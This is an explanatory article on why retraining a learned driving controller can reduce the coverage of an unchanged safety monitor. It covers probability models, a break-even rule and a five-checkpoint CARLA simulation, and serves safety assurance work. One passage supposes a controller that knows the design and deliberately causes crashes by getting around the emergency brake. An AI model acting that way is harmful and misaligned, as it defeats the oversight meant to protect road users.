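# How retraining a learned controller can weaken a fixed safety monitor

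## The controller, the safety monitor and what coverage means

A safety monitor watches a machine for hazards and intervenes, for instance by braking, when an accident is close. The controller chooses the machine's actions. In some self-driving cars, the controller is a neural network that learned to drive from data, and its developers keep training it after the car is on the road. The monitor is usually far simpler and doesn't change. Retraining changes which mistakes the controller makes, so a monitor that caught most of the old mistakes may catch a smaller share of the new ones. The system, meaning the controller and the monitor together, can then have more accidents even though the controller on its own would have fewer.

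### A car with an emergency brake

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe a simple version of the design. One neural network does everything from perception to motion control. The monitor is an emergency brake with its own lidar, which fires laser pulses and measures distances from the reflections. The monitor uses two successive scans to estimate how fast the car is closing on whatever is in front of it, then works out whether the gap leaves room to stop. If the gap is running out and the controller has not braked, the monitor brakes. The separate sensor matters because low sun could blind both components at once if they relied on the same camera.

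Suppose full braking slows the car by roughly 7 meters per second every second, and the monitor takes about a fifth of a second to react. At 50 km/h, the car then needs about 17 meters to stop. The lidar detects a truck standing in the lane from much farther away than that, so the monitor can stop the car in time. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 8 meters ahead, the car hits them at nearly 40 km/h, even though the monitor detects them and brakes. At 25 km/h, the car stops in about 5 meters and nobody is hurt. The monitor applies the same rule in both cases, so whether the pedestrian is hit depends on the speed the controller chose.

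Engineers have many names for the safety monitor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists "checkers", "safety bags", "safety kernels" and "guardian agents", among others, and treats simplicity as a key characteristic because a simple component can reach high reliability. However, *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that a simple monitor tends to forbid some safe actions. For example, it may keep such a wide margin around obstacles that the car cannot enter a tight alley. Designers are then tempted to let the controller overrule the monitor. The paper warns against this because a faulty controller could switch off the protection just when the car needed it.

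Commercial systems use the same basic layout. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned driving model whose proposed trajectories go through a separate onboard validation layer. That layer is itself AI-based, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), so unlike a laser and a braking rule, it could change through retraining too. The driver-assistance software that NVIDIA supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA is closer to the laser example, because it runs an end-to-end neural network for the core driving beside a parallel "classical" safety stack.

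### Reinforcement learning, and why developers keep retraining

Developers can train a controller by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. OpenAI's *Key Concepts in RL* defines the main terms. The state is the condition of the world at a given moment, such as the position and speed of every car and pedestrian, though in practice the controller observes only part of it. The controller takes an action, such as braking lightly, and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. (Most of the literature calls the learner an "agent"; the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that engineers call it a "controller".) In a neural network, the policy depends on the weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training repeatedly updates the weights to make actions that led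 to a high total reward more likely. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training. A later checkpoint has had more training than an earlier one, but Terrosi and colleagues note that it need not perform better.

The reward scores driving as a whole, which can include progress and comfort as well as crashes, and it doesn't have to reflect whether the monitor would have caught a given mistake. The controller also uses the same weights in every situation, so an update that improves merging on highways can change what the car does at a crosswalk.

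Retraining is a concern because developers have to do it often. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes roads as an "open world", where a car will sooner or later meet a kind of vehicle that was missing from its training data. The report concludes that developers need to continually detect such novelties, collect data on them and retrain. It also finds that learned components have significant error rates, so developers always have something left to fix. Waymo uses two training loops. In the inner loop, the driving model practices in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties. In the outer loop, an automated critic flags poor driving on real trips, better alternatives become new training data, and Waymo releases the retrained model once it finds no unreasonable risk under its safety framework.

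### Four outcomes and one ratio

A controller failure is an action that would end in an accident if no monitor intervened. With a monitor on board, there are four possible outcomes:

- The controller drives safely and the monitor does nothing. This is the safe outcome, and in any decent car it is by far the most common.
- The controller fails and the monitor prevents the accident: a covered failure.
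- The controller fails and the monitor misses it, or brakes too late, as with the pedestrian at 50 km/h. This is an uncovered failure, and an accident follows.
- The controller would have been safe, but the monitor intervenes anyway: a false alarm.

Coverage is the number of covered failures divided by the number of all controller failures. If the controller alone would have crashed 100 times and the monitor prevents 80 of those crashes, coverage is 80%. The accident rate follows directly:

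accident rate = controller-failure rate × (1 − coverage)

The formula leaves out accidents that the monitor itself causes. A false alarm can make the car brake hard on an open road, and the car behind may not stop in time. Terrosi and colleagues exclude these accidents from their work but point out that retraining could make the problem worse, if the controller learns bold maneuvers that trigger the brake even though it would complete them safely.

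Coverage depends on the controller as well as the monitor, unlike the range of the monitor's laser, because every failure in the denominator comes from the controller. A figure of 80% therefore describes one monitor with one controller on one set of roads.

### The argument for assessing the monitor once

The formula suggests a way to show that a car is safe with less driving. Suppose the controller fails once in 10,000 km and the monitor misses one failure in a hundred, so the car has one accident per million kilometers. To observe ten accidents, a tester would have to drive about 10 million km, and repeat this after every retraining. Observing ten controller failures takes only about 100,000 km, and the tester can measure coverage separately by staging a few thousand hazards in a simulator. Multiplying the controller's failure rate by the fraction of failures the monitor misses then gives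 the accident rate. The monitor does not change, so its coverage seems to need measuring only once. The developers can then retrain as often as they like, and each time retraining halves the controller's failure rate, the accident rate should halve too.

Runtime assurance is a family of designs in which a checked rule replaces the controller's action with a backup action before safety is lost. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets the goal that the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe, should rest on the rule alone, so that developers may retrain or replace the learned part "without repeating the safety argument". The idea goes back at least to Simplex, a 1998 architecture for upgrading control software safely while it runs. The paper shows that this is possible under strict conditions. Apart from a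 small and bounded risk, the rule must never leave an unsafe action on its list of permitted ones, whatever the controller proposes. The controller must have no other route to the steering and brakes, and a certified fallback must be ready to take over.

An emergency brake that stops 80% of one controller's crashes does not meet the first of those conditions. The argument works only if the brake still stops at least 80% of crashes after the controller is retrained. Terrosi and colleagues call the shortcut "illusory" and built a driving simulation in which it fails. The underlying probability model comes from Popov and Strigini's *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010).

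Koopman and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a thought experiment that needs no measurement. They ask whether a controller that knew every detail of the design could cause an accident if it tried. With a forward-looking emergency brake, it could do so by racing past parked vans or swerving sideways into a cyclist. The car's safety therefore depends partly on the controller, and changing the controller changes how safe the car is. Retraining can accidentally produce the same kinds of behavior, which the brake would not prevent.

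### How retraining changes the overlap

We can think of the situations a car might meet as points on a map. The failure region is the set of situations in which the current checkpoint produces a controller failure, and the monitor's area is the set that the monitor can rescue. Coverage is the share of the failure region that lies inside the monitor's area, with common situations counting for more than rare ones. Retraining leaves the monitor's laser and braking rule unchanged but moves the failure region. The region may shrink, and it may also spread into places where the earlier checkpoint drove well. Either way, its overlap with the monitor's area is likely to change. The map leaves out how the controller got into a situation, but the pedestrian example shows that this partly determines whether the monitor can rescue it. A failure can therefore become one the monitor can't rescue without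 changing its place on the map.

Quite different events can therefore lower coverage, and only some of them hurt anyone. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for a car that meets the same 1,000 test situations before and after retraining.

| What retraining does | Controller failures | Covered | Uncovered (accidents) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the old checkpoint) | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
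| Removes 60 covered failures | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Turns 10 covered failures into uncovered ones | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Turns 10 safe situations into accidents | 110 | 80 | 30 | 73% |
| Removes 60 covered failures and turns 10 safe situations into accidents | 50 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

Suppose first that the controller learns to brake for stationary trucks. The monitor already caught those failures, so removing them prevents no accidents, and the remaining failures are harder to catch on average. Coverage falls from 80% to 50% while the number of accidents stays at 20. This is harmless for people on the road, and the ride has fewer emergency stops. But it undermines the safety argument, because a developer who still assumed 80% coverage would expect 8 accidents from the new checkpoint rather than the actual 20.

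A covered failure can also become an uncovered one. The old checkpoint drove past parked vans at 25 km/h and failed to brake for the pedestrian, but the monitor stopped the car in time. The new checkpoint also fails to brake, but it drives down the same street at 50 km/h, too fast for the monitor to prevent the collision. Testing the checkpoints without the monitor would not reveal this difference, since both would hit the pedestrian.

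In the remaining case, the old checkpoint gave way to a cyclist coming in from the side. The new one does not, and a monitor that measures the gap in front of the car reacts too late or never. A regression is a situation that an earlier checkpoint handled safely and a later one does not. Many regressions do no damage because the monitor catches them, but it does not catch these ten in time.

The size of the fall in coverage is a poor guide to the harm. The harmless change lowered coverage by 30 points, while the two harmful ones lowered it by 10 and 7. A single round of retraining can also combine these changes, fixing a large batch of easy failures and introducing a few new ones, as in the last row. There the controller's failures fall from 100 to 50, which would look like a clear improvement to anyone who tested the controller alone. But the car's accidents rise from 20 to 30, when they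 would have fallen to 10 if coverage had stayed constant.

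## Why coverage depends on the controller, in probability theory

The last row of that table uses invented numbers, but the arithmetic applies beyond cars. Popov and Strigini worked it out in 2010 for any machine in which one part does the work and a simpler part checks it. They call the parts the "primary" and the "checker". In a self-driving car, the primary is the controller and the checker is the safety monitor. Their paper is about ordinary software and doesn't cover machine learning. Its results still apply to retrained controllers, because retraining changes which failures a controller has, much as fixing a bug changes which failures a program has.

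Software engineers had run into a similar problem in the 1980s. Some critical systems run several programs side by side, written by separate teams to the same specification, in the hope that they won't all fail at once. Knight and Leveson tested 27 such programs. As Ghanem recounts in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than if their failures had been independent. Engineers mostly didn't extend this suspicion to checkers. A checker is simple and does a different job from the program it checks, so they found it plausible that the two would rarely go wrong together. Popov and Strigini show that predicting how often the whole system fails is no easier with a checker than with a second program, though they don't argue against using checkers.

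### The pairs that reach the checker

A demand, x, is one occasion on which the machine has to act. For a car, x could be an encounter with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van 8 meters ahead. The environment determines how likely each demand is, and the demand profile Q(x) gives those probabilities. The primary responds to the demand with an output, y. For the car, y is how the controller drives through the encounter, including its speed and whether it brakes.

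The checker judges the pair (x, y). Its alarm set is the set of pairs for which it raises an alarm, and this set stays the same unless someone changes the checker. When y is wrong, the checker detects the failure if the pair is in the alarm set and misses it otherwise. Popov and Strigini model only detection, but note that the reasoning is very similar for recovery. For an emergency brake, we can restrict the set to pairs for which the brake also stops the car in time. The set then includes (pedestrian, 25 km/h without braking) but not (pedestrian, 50 km/h without braking).

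Popov and Strigini give the example of a program that must compute sin(x) to within 5%. The checker applies two rules: the output may not exceed 1, and it may not exceed x by more than a small margin. At x = 1, the correct answer is about 0.84. If a bug makes the program return 1.2, the checker raises the alarm, but if a different bug makes it return 0.5, the output satisfies both rules and the checker misses the error. So the same checker, on the same demand, has 100% coverage with one buggy program and 0% with the other. They conclude that the idea of measuring a checker in isolation is "suspect or meaningless".

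Once we fix the program and the demand, nothing is random about whether the program fails or whether the checker catches the failure. We need probability because nobody knows all of a program's faults or which demand will come next. Popov and Strigini therefore treat development as a random draw from all the programs the developers might have produced. They write L(x, y) for the probability that the drawn program answers demand x with output y. A particular checkpoint is a single draw, but we can still get probabilities between 0 and 1 for it by grouping many slightly different encounters into one type of situation.

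The probability that a pair (x, y) reaches the checker is Q(x)L(x, y). Retraining the controller changes L but not the alarm set, so a different mix of pairs falls inside and outside that set.

### Deriving the covariance formula

Two quantities summarize what happens in each situation x. The controller's failure probability, f(x), is the total probability of all the wrong outputs. The monitor's coverage in that situation, C(x), is the share of this probability that lies inside the alarm set. Averaging over the demand profile, which we can write as E[...], gives:

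P(controller failure) = E[f]

P(covered failure) = E[f × C]

coverage = E[f × C] / E[f]

In the last line, each situation counts in proportion to how often the controller fails in it. A situation that the controller always handles well contributes nothing, however well the monitor would work there.

An uncovered failure is a failure that the monitor does not catch, so its probability is E[f] − E[f × C]. The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high in the same places. By definition, cov(f, C) = E[f × C] − E[f] × E[C]. Substituting this gives the formula in the 2010 paper:

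P(uncovered failure) = E[f] × (1 − E[C]) − cov(f, C)

The first term combines the controller's failure rate and the monitor's average performance, measured separately. The covariance corrects for where the controller fails. If the controller fails mostly in situations that the monitor handles well, the covariance is positive and there are fewer accidents than the first term predicts, but there are more if it fails mostly where the monitor is weak.

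Popov and Strigini warn that E[C] is easy to mistake for coverage. Testers commonly divide the demands into classes, estimate the checker's performance in each class, and average the results according to how common each class is, which yields E[C]. The true coverage is E[C] + cov(f, C)/E[f], and this procedure provides no information about the second term. Since the sign of the covariance is unknown, E[C] may overestimate the true coverage.

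The covariance is zero if C is the same in every situation. Moving the controller's failures from one situation to another then makes no difference, so coverage depends only on the monitor. A perfect monitor, with C = 1 everywhere, is the extreme case. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) considers components simple enough to support a plausible claim of "perfection". An emergency brake that senses only what is ahead is far from perfect. Its specification leaves gaps, so even a flawless implementation would miss some failures.

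### A retraining that improves the controller and adds accidents

Suppose a car meets only two, equally common types of situation. In the first, something is standing in the lane ahead, and the monitor prevents 90% of the crashes that the controller would cause. In the second, something comes in from the side, and the monitor prevents 10%. Retraining does not change these percentages. The failure probabilities below are far too high for a real car, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

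| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Controller failure probability, obstacle ahead (C = 0.9) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Controller failure probability, from the side (C = 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Controller failures overall, E[f] | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Covered failures, E[f × C] | 0.091 | 0.012 |
| Coverage | 83% | 30% |
| cov(f, C) | +0.036 | −0.008 |
| Accidents (uncovered failures) | 0.019 | 0.028 |

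After retraining, the controller on its own fails 64% less often, but the car has 47% more accidents. The share of the controller's failures that involve an obstacle ahead, where the brake works well, fell from 91% to 25%. The covariance changes sign because the controller used to be most likely to fail in the situation the monitor handles best, and is now most likely to fail in the one it handles worst.

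Suppose a tester stages equal numbers of both types of hazard and finds that the monitor prevents half of the crashes. This fraction is E[C], and it is 50% both before and after retraining. The tester multiplies the controller's failure rate by the remaining 50% and predicts that accidents fell from 0.055 to 0.020. The first figure is almost three times too high and the second is too low, and accidents actually rose. Applying the old coverage of 83% to the new controller underestimates its accidents even more, since it gives 0.007 when the actual figure is 0.028.

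Ghanem, who writes about AI models that check code from other AI models, uses the same formula with the sign reversed, because he tracks the checker's misses rather than its catches. He treats independence as a property of the checker and the program together, so the same checker can be independent of one program's errors and correlated with another's. To measure this, he proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone planted independently. A ratio of 1 means independence. In the example above, with the staged hazards as the planted flaws, the ratio rises from 0.35 to 1.4.

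The example holds C fixed for simplicity. In Popov and Strigini's model, C(x) depends on which wrong outputs the controller produces, so retraining can change it too. Suppose the controller fails as often as before in both situations but now approaches obstacles faster, so the brake prevents only 60% of those crashes instead of 90%. Accidents then rise from 0.019 to 0.049.

The model also assumes a fixed demand profile, Q, which is less realistic for a moving car than for a program that waits for inputs. A driver who often changes lanes meets more vehicles from the side than one who stays in lane. Retraining can therefore also change Q by changing which encounters the car gets into. Like the simpler accident-rate formula, the model ignores false alarms.

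### The break-even rule

Rearranging the accident-rate formula gives a simple rule for when retraining does harm. The system gets worse when

(1 − new coverage) / (1 − old coverage) > old failure rate / new failure rate

The left side is how many times larger the missed share has become, and the right side is how many times rarer controller failures have become. In the example, the missed share grew from 17% to 70%, a factor of about 4.1, while controller failures became only 2.75 times rarer, so accidents rose. Coverage could have fallen from 83% to 52.5% before the car became less safe.

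Under this rule, a better monitor can lose less coverage before accidents increase. Suppose retraining halves the controller's failure rate. Accidents then increase if coverage falls below 60% for a monitor that used to catch 80% of failures, or below 98% for one that used to catch 99%. The drop from 99% to 98% is hard to detect, because a tester needs to observe well over a thousand controller failures to tell the two apart with any confidence, and a good controller produces few failures.

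Leaving aside accidents the monitor causes, the system can't crash more often than the controller would on its own. So if the new controller alone would fail no more often than the old system crashed, the update can't have increased crashes, even if the monitor now catches nothing. If the old coverage was 80%, this requires a fivefold reduction in controller failures, and if it was 99%, a hundredfold reduction. In the example, the controller's failure rate would have had to fall to 0.019, but it only fell to 0.04.

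Applying the rule requires the new coverage, which a developer can learn only from the new controller's failures. By then, the developer could just as well count the failures the monitor missed. So the rule explains why a system got worse, but it doesn't reduce the testing needed.

A developer who sees coverage fall might add a second monitor, but it will help less if it has the same weak spots as the first. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out the general case for language models whose answers have to pass several checks in a row. Errors that survive the first check are disproportionately hard to detect, so a second check of the same kind has lower coverage than the first. In one calculation, each check catches 70% of errors on average and half of the original answers are wrong. About 0.2% of the answers that passed five checks would still be wrong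 if the checks failed independently, compared with 4.7% if their failures were moderately correlated.

The same thing happens with the two-situation car if it has a second brake that performs like the first in each type of situation and misses independently of it within each type. After retraining, the first brake prevents 30% of accidents, but the second prevents only 13% of those that remain, because nearly all of them come from the side. A sideways-facing radar would prevent many more of them.

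### Updates that cannot make the system worse

According to Popov and Strigini, an improvement to a primary is guaranteed in advance to help the system only if it adds no failures. The new version has to succeed on some demand where the old one failed, and it may not fail on any demand where the old one succeeded. Their example of an update without this guarantee is a bug fix that removes failures the checker was catching but introduces a bug the checker misses.

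For a car, the condition must also require that the remaining failures stay as easy for the monitor to catch as they were before. A controller can add no failures and still make an old one harder to catch, as when the car approaches the pedestrian at 50 km/h instead of 25. Even when the full condition holds, the accident rate stays the same if every failure that disappears was already covered.

A weaker condition is enough to keep the accident rate from rising. An update can add any number of covered failures, as long as every uncovered failure of the new version was already an uncovered failure of the old one. Passengers would experience more emergency stops, but no encounter that used to end safely would now end in a crash.

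Most real updates probably violate both conditions somewhere. Accidents then rise if the update adds uncovered failures at a higher rate than it removes them. In the example, retraining removed uncovered failures with obstacles ahead at a rate of 0.009 and added uncovered failures with obstacles from the side at a rate of 0.018. It also removed covered failures with obstacles ahead at a rate of 0.081, which accounts for nearly all of the controller's apparent progress but does not affect the accident rate.

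*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates the worst case for an updated system when the evidence comes from the old one's record. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 10,000 demands, and an assessor is 95% confident that the new one is no worse. Without further information, the assessor must allow for a 5% chance that the new system fails on every demand. The lowest expected failure rate the assessor can claim is therefore about 1 in 20, which is 500 times the old rate. Testing the new system quickly rules out the most extreme possibilities, but the example shows how strongly the claim depends on the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse.

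Littlewood and colleagues add that replacing a component with one that meets its specification more reliably can still make the system less reliable, if the specification misstates what the system needs from the component. "Crash less often without the monitor" would be such a specification for a controller that always drives with the monitor.

### Fixing the parts of a redundant system

The 2010 paper compares systems before and after a change without modeling how the developers choose what to fix. Popov and Littlewood (2004) had already studied that process for a different design in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. In that design, two programs do the same job side by side, and the system fails only if both fail on the same demand. Developers test each program and fix the faults they find. Popov and Littlewood examined whether this improves the system as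 much as it improves the individual programs.

It depends on the tests. The paper assumes that testers notice every failure in a test and that every repair works without introducing new faults. If each program gets its own independently chosen set of tests, testing creates no new link between their failures. If both programs go through the same tests, it does, because both lose the faults that those tests reveal and keep the ones that they don't. For two programs from the same development process, the probability that both fail on demand x after testing is:

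separate tests: ζ(x)²

shared tests: ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x, T))

Here ζ(x) is the probability that a program still fails on x after testing. ξ(x, T) is the same probability for one set of tests T, and the variance measures how much it differs between sets. To see where the extra term comes from, suppose that every program starts with the same fault, and a set of tests has an even chance of revealing it. Both programs keep the fault a quarter of the time if they are tested with separate sets and half the time if they share one, although each program alone is equally reliable in both cases.

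Separate tests aren't always better. If good tests take a lot of work to design but little to run, developers do better to combine both sets and run every test on both programs. If the two programs come from different development methods, the variance becomes a covariance that could in principle be negative, and shared tests might then produce the more reliable system. Popov and Littlewood don't know how realistic that is.

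Their most striking case is back-to-back testing, in which the testers have no answer key and look for demands on which the two programs disagree. The testers therefore miss any failure in which both programs give the same wrong output. Suppose each program fails on 10 of 1,000 demands, and on 2 of those demands both give the same wrong output. Testing reveals the other 8 failures in each program, and the developers fix them. Each program now fails a fifth as often, but the system still fails on the same 2 demands, because it already survived the failures that the developers fixed.

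Something similar could happen with a controller and a monitor if developers collect their training examples only from successful emergency stops. Retraining would then remove only failures the monitor already catches, and the car would have as many accidents as before. Developers of real cars have other sources of examples, such as crashes and simulated hazards, so the effect would be weaker in practice. Terrosi and colleagues leave for future work the related question of whether using the monitor's alerts in training would make coverage fall further.

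Under the 2004 model's assumption of perfect repairs, though, testing may improve the system's reliability less than hoped, but it never makes the system less reliable than it was before.

### How far and how often coverage falls

Popov and Strigini point out that a change in the primary's faults can move coverage to any value between 0 and 1, though they consider the extremes unlikely. In the two-situation example, coverage has to stay between 10% and 90%, the monitor's worst and best results. Suppose that retraining had eliminated all failures with obstacles from the side and reduced the failure rate with obstacles ahead to 0.08. The controller's overall failure rate would be 0.04, as in the table, so nobody could distinguish the two outcomes by testing the controller alone. But coverage would be 90%, and the accident rate would be 0.004, a seventh of the rate in the table.

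Measured coverage sometimes still applies after conditions change. Popov and Strigini describe a computer that must withstand cosmic rays. Engineers can expose it to much stronger radiation than it will meet in use and count how many of the resulting errors its checks detect. If the radiation is of the same kind and hits the same parts, it produces more errors but in the same mix, so coverage should stay the same. This does not hold if errors arrive so fast that a new one strikes before the computer has dealt with the last. Retraining that made every type of controller failure rarer by the same factor would also leave coverage unchanged. But no physical law makes retraining work like this, so a developer who relied on it would need evidence.

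There is reason to suspect that coverage will fall more often than it rises, because some situations may be hard for both the controller and the monitor. Ghanem shows that cov(f, C) can't be positive if the same underlying difficulty makes the controller more likely to fail and the monitor more likely to miss. An early checkpoint also fails in plenty of easy situations, and if training fixes those first, the remaining failures will be the ones that are hard for the monitor too. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found a similar pattern in language models, where the same verifier caught fewer of the errors that stronger models made.

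The argument is weaker for a camera-based controller with a laser-based brake. Low sun is hard for the camera but makes little difference to the laser, while a cyclist coming from the side may be easy for the controller and nearly impossible for the brake to handle. Training also may not remove failures in the order the argument requires. A developer who focuses training on side-on encounters would probably raise coverage.

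Predicting the new coverage from theory alone would require knowing f and C for the new controller in every situation. But van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla note in *On the effectiveness of run-time checks* (2005) that a check's effectiveness depends on the program's unknown faults. Developers who knew the faults precisely enough to make the prediction would presumably fix them. Popov and Littlewood leave open whether anyone can estimate the relevant variances and covariances in practice. Popov and Strigini accept that methods based on wrong assumptions, such as constant coverage, are often accurate enough in some areas of engineering, but say that only experiments can show where. In the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, coverage in the lightest traffic fell from 76% to 57% between the first and last checkpoints. They say this proves that the effect can occur but doesn't show how common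 such falls are in real systems.

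## A driving simulation of one monitor and five training checkpoints

Terrosi and colleagues looked for a case where ordinary training lowers coverage enough to add accidents, since probability theory doesn't settle whether this would ever happen. They trained a simulated car, saved its controller at five points and tested each version with the same emergency brake. They knew of no earlier study of how improving a learned component affects its monitor. The controller that crashed least on its own did not crash least with the brake.

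### Five controllers and 2,400 scenarios

The car drove through a town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The team trained the controller with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, such as how far to turn the wheel. They saved five checkpoints, C1 to C5, each trained further from the one before. They stopped training while the car still drove badly, and C1 crashed about once per kilometer.

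The monitor was the non-learning emergency brake described earlier, here with a simulated lidar.

CARLA's town has 150 predefined locations. The team used each as the start of a trip through 15 others, which they picked at random. They combined every trip with four levels of traffic:

- h0: 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles
- h1: twice as many pedestrians
- h2: twice as many vehicles
- h3: twice as many of both

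They ran each combination with four random seeds, numbers that fix the simulator's random choices. That makes 150 × 4 × 4 = 2,400 scenarios, or 600 per traffic level, and each of the five checkpoints drove all of them.

### Replaying each crash with the brake active

To measure coverage, the team had to find out which of the controller's crashes the monitor would have prevented. Repeating each trip with the brake switched on would not reliably show this, because a false alarm could change the trip before the crash. For example, if a false alarm slows the car halfway through the trip, the pedestrian it hit the first time may already be on the sidewalk when the car reaches the crossing. The crash then doesn't happen, and the team can't tell whether the brake could have prevented it.

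The team therefore replayed each run in a controlled way:

1. The controller drives the trip without the monitor until it crashes or reaches the destination. The team records the starting conditions and every command.
2. The simulator repeats the run with the recorded commands. The monitor watches through its lidar and can raise alarms, but they have no effect on the car.
3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, the brake becomes active. If the monitor raises an alarm from then on, the car brakes.
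4. If the car avoids the crash, the failure counts as covered. Otherwise it counts as an accident.

The team chose two seconds based on the car's top speed of 50 km/h, the reaction time and the braking distance. At that speed, the car travels 28 meters in two seconds, while the brake in the earlier pedestrian example needed about 17 meters to stop it. Any alarm before the last two seconds counts as false, even if the monitor had detected the obstacle that the car later hit.

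Terrosi and colleagues could have saved work by feeding recorded lidar data to the monitor. That would have shown whether the monitor raised an alarm, but not whether the car then stopped in time.

Both runs in a pair contain the same crash, so chance differences between separate drives don't affect the comparison as long as the replay is exact. If the repeated run drifts slightly, the car may miss the pedestrian without the monitor's help, and the monitor would wrongly be credited with preventing the crash. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) checked for drift in a related method for simulated robot arms, and all 3,000 test replays reproduced the recorded movements exactly. Terrosi and colleagues describe their replays as exact but don't report a similar check.

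### The safest controller and the safest system

The table gives the results per kilometer, with failures counted without the monitor and accidents with it.

| Traffic | Measure | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | Failures per km | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 76% | 69% | 72% | 57% |
| | Accidents per km | 0.228 | 0.120 | 0.205 | 0.151 | 0.125 |
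| h1 | Failures per km | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 73% | 70% | 66% | 54% |
| | Accidents per km | 0.257 | 0.130 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.147 |
| h2 | Failures per km | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 71% | 75% | 71% | 73% | 60% |
| | Accidents per km | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.220 | 0.213 | 0.204 |
| h3 | Failures per km | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| | Coverage | 73% | 74% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
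| | Accidents per km | 0.262 | 0.192 | 0.237 | 0.240 | 0.220 |

Training as a whole made the system safer. C5 with the brake had fewer accidents than C1 with the brake at every traffic level, from 45% fewer in h0 to 16% fewer in h3. Coverage fell by 11 to 19 points, but the controller's own failures fell by more than enough to compensate.

At all four traffic levels, C5 was the safest controller on its own, but C2 was the safest when paired with the monitor.

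In h2, C2 failed 0.69 times per kilometer and the monitor missed 25% of those failures, which left 0.69 × 0.25 = 0.1725 accidents per kilometer. C5 failed 0.51 times per kilometer, but the monitor missed 40% of those failures, which left 0.51 × 0.40 = 0.204. So C5 failed 26% less often than C2 but had 18% more accidents. This follows from the break-even rule, since the missed share grew by a factor of 1.6 while the failure rate fell by a factor of only 1.35.

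Accidents also rose from C2 to C5 at the other three levels, by about 4% in h0 and 14% in both h1 and h3. The rise was smallest in h0 because the controller improved most there, and that 42% improvement almost offset a 19-point fall in coverage.

A developer who tested each new controller without the monitor would have compared C5 with C2, although this pairing may look hand-picked because the two are not neighboring checkpoints. C3 and C4 both did worse than C2 at every traffic level, so the developer would have rejected them and kept C2 on the road. C5 would have been the first version to beat C2, and releasing it would have increased accidents.

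Between neighboring checkpoints, the same pattern appears only once, from C3 to C4 in h1, where controller failures fell by 6% and accidents rose by 7%. Over the same step in h2, controller failures rose by 4% and accidents fell by 3%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A developer who measured coverage with C2 and assumed that it still held for C5 would have predicted 0.107 accidents per kilometer for C5, averaged over the four traffic levels. That is 31% lower than C2's rate of 0.154. The measured rate for C5 was 0.174, 13% higher than C2's. Terrosi and colleagues point out that the assumption understates C5's accident rate by 39%.

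### Covered failures removed, accidents added

Terrosi and colleagues don't say how much of the fall in coverage was harmless, but multiplying their failure rates by their coverage figures gives a rough estimate. The next table shows the results for C2 and C5, per 1,000 km. Its fourth column shows what C5's coverage would have been if only covered failures had changed and accidents had stayed at C2's level.

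| Traffic | Covered failures, C2 → C5 | Accidents, C2 → C5 | Coverage if accidents had not changed | Actual coverage, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | 380 → 165 | 120 → 125 | 58% | 76% → 57% |
| h1 | 350 → 173 | 130 → 147 | 57% | 73% → 54% |
| h2 | 518 → 306 | 173 → 204 | 64% | 75% → 60% |
| h3 | 548 → 330 | 192 → 220 | 63% | 74% → 60% |

Most of the fall in coverage was therefore harmless. In h2, about 11 of the 15 lost points came from covered failures that C5 no longer produced, and about 4 came from the extra accidents. In h0, nearly all of the fall was harmless. On balance, C5 improved on C2 only by avoiding crashes that the brake was already preventing.

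These figures are net changes. In h2, C5 had about 32 more accidents per 1,000 km than C2. It might have had all of C2's accidents plus 32 more, or it might have eliminated 100 of them and added 132. The totals would be the same, but the controller would have changed far more in the second case.

The totals also don't show where the added accidents came from. Some may be regressions, and others may be failures that the monitor used to catch. C5 may also have encountered situations that C2 never did.

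Every checkpoint drove the same 2,400 scenarios, so the team could have compared C2 and C5 run by run, but they published only totals. Even a run-by-run comparison would be incomplete, because two controllers that start a scenario in identical conditions meet different traffic as soon as one brakes a little earlier than the other. In h2, C2 crashed after about 1.4 km on average and C5 after about 2 km, so C5 also drove stretches of road that C2 never reached. The replay compares each controller with itself, with and without the brake. Finding regressions requires a test that puts both checkpoints in the same situation.

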